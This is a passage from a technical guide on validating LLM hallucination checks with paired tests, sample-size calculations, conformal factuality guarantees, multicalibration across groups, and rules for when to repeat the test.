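Only the 60 errors on which the two methods disagree affect the difference. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the difference on each item, which here gives an interval of ±3.8 points. P(True) now appears to be 1 to 9 points better. If the differences were as strongly clustered by company as in the earlier example, the interval would widen back to ±6.5 points and the result would be inconclusive.

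Miller's formula for sample size can show in advance whether a comparison is worth running. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about

n = 7.85 × (variance of the differences) / d²

In this example the variance is 0.1475, so detecting a 5-point difference takes about 460 independent errors. With a clustering factor of 1.73, it takes about three times as many.

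#### The decision

P(True) meets the publisher's conditions and beats likelihood by a wide margin, but so far only on errors the tester inserted. Suppose the tester also collects 60 relation errors the model made on its own, and the check catches 33 of them, or 55%. Even if those errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 68%, so the tester can't tell whether recall reaches the required 60%.

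The publisher could reasonably use the check on trial to choose which claims the reader verifies. The check shouldn't delete claims automatically, because in every 1,000 claims it would remove 95 true ones along with 35 false ones. During the trial, the reader should also verify a random sample of claims that the check didn't flag. Otherwise the publisher will never see the errors the check misses and can't estimate its recall on the model's own errors more precisely.

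### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods choose a threshold in a way that guarantees a maximum error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied the idea to long answers. Their method removes claims with low confidence until, with a chosen probability such as 90%, every remaining claim is true. It works as follows:

1. Collect some texts, split them into claims, give each claim a confidence score and label it true or false.
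2. For each text, find the lowest safe cut-off, above which all the claims are true. If the only false claim has a confidence of 0.6, any cut-off above 0.6 is safe.
3. Sort the n cut-offs from lowest to highest. For a permitted error rate α, choose the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. In each new text, remove the claims below that cut-off.

With 99 texts and an α of 10%, the chosen cut-off is the 90th lowest of their safe cut-offs. If a new text comes from the same source as the 99, its own safe cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the chosen cut-off, in which case the chosen cut-off is safe for the new text too.

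The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor, but a poor score means removing more true claims. Using GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of entirely correct biographies from 30% to 80% while keeping most of the claims.

A tester can use the same reasoning to guarantee recall on relation errors. The tester sorts the error scores of 99 relation errors from lowest to highest, then flags every claim that scores at least as high as the 30th. A new relation error from the same source then has a 70% chance of being caught. Similarly, *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) uses examples without hallucinations to limit the rate of false alarms. Each method controls only one of the two rates, so a threshold with guaranteed recall could still flag most true claims.

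#### What the guarantee assumes

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the labelled examples and the new ones could be swapped without changing the probabilities. Inserted errors generally aren't exchangeable with a model's own errors. Separate claims from a few long texts generally aren't exchangeable either, which is why Mohri and Hashimoto treat each text as one example. The labels also have to be correct.

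*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that a conformal method can miss its target when conditions change. In one experiment, the method met its 90% target exactly in the first round, but fell to 73.9% when the models were under pressure in a condition called "unanimous-wrong". Among cases chosen as especially vulnerable, the rate fell from 87.3% to 47.4%.

The 70% is also an average over possible sets of labelled examples. With a particular set of 99 errors, the actual recall could plausibly be from 61% to 79%, so a large sample is still needed even with a conformal guarantee.

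A guarantee for all errors together may not hold for one type, even when every assumption holds. The earlier threshold that caught 85% of entity errors and 35% of relation errors would satisfy a guarantee of 80% recall on that mixture. A tester can't avoid the problem by asking for a guarantee on each individual claim or prompt. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that no method can achieve such a guarantee exactly with a finite sample without strong assumptions.

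#### Guarantees within groups

Between those extremes, a tester can aim for a guarantee that holds within each of several groups. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) tested this on biographies that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B wrote about 8,541 people. They divided the people into 77 overlapping groups using attributes such as sex. They calibrated three kinds of confidence score, including P(True), on 80% of the people and tested the scores on the rest.

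Ordinary calibration worked well on average but not in every group. For a consistency score with Llama, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.00022 overall and 0.058 in the worst group. The square roots of these figures give typical gaps of about 1.5 and 24 percentage points. Some of the difference may be noise, because the worst of 77 groups will look bad partly by chance.

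Multicalibration reduces these gaps. One version repeatedly finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest error, taking group size into account, and corrects the scores there. Another fits a regression on the original score and group membership. The regression reduced the typical gap in the worst group from 24 points to about 8.

Even with this regression, P(True) on Llama's biographies had a Brier score of 0.250 in its worst group, the same as answering 0.5 every time.

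Liu and Wu found the same weakness in conformal methods, which almost exactly met their targets overall but missed them within groups by up to 10 points on average. Versions that accounted for the groups did better, though the improvement was smaller than for calibration.

The simplest such version gives each group its own threshold. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that this guarantees the target within every group, again assuming exchangeability. Small groups get more cautious thresholds and lose more true claims. With a permitted error rate of 10%, a group needs at least nine labelled texts, because the rule in step 3 uses the ninth cut-off and eight texts provide only eight. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of forecasts for Alzheimer's disease, corrected the failures in most high-risk groups,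 but not in the rarest ones, which had fewer than 20 cases for calibration.

Noh and colleagues define groups by the prompt and the claims, while Liu and Wu define them by facts about the person. A publisher can identify either kind of group before anyone checks the text, but can't identify the type of error until someone does. The publisher could therefore set separate thresholds for claims that use "founded" and claims that use "acquired", but would still have to measure recall on relation errors within each group.

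### When to repeat the test

A validation applies to one model, one prompt and one kind of material. Some changes need a new test, while others need only a new calculation:

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New model version | Run the test again and choose a new threshold |
| New wording of the question or general instructions | Run the test again on the same claims |
| New language | Translate the claims, have speakers check them, and run the test separately |
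| New subject | Build new pairs and choose a new threshold |
| New base rate only | Recalculate precision and calibration |

A new version of a model needs a new test even if it answers questions better, because further training can change how its probabilities relate to truth. P(True) also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Bakman and colleagues added an instruction to be confident and avoid hesitation, many scores became less accurate. With GPT-4o-mini, a similar prompt hurt scores based on token probabilities most, while consistency checks were less affected. Typing errors and earlier conversation had little effect on most scores, so testing them is a lower priority. The tester should also include paraphrases of the claims, since Mahaut and colleagues found that rewording a fact could reverse a probe's classification of it.

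The weak results that Srey and colleagues found in Hindi and Thai are a good reason not to rely on an English test for other languages. Results can differ just as much between subjects. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), two scores based on a model's internal activations reached an AUROC of 0.92 on the most severe errors in mathematics. An attention-based score did best on history, but with an AUROC of only 0.75. That score also reached 0.96 on irrelevant answers but did far worse than guessing on incoherent ones.

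A paired comparison, in which the old and new versions are tested on the same claims, needs fewer claims. If the two versions disagree on a fifth of the errors, about 150 independent errors are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in recall. The tester should keep the claims private and add new ones for each major version, because a model trained on a published test set may recognise its false claims without getting better at finding others.
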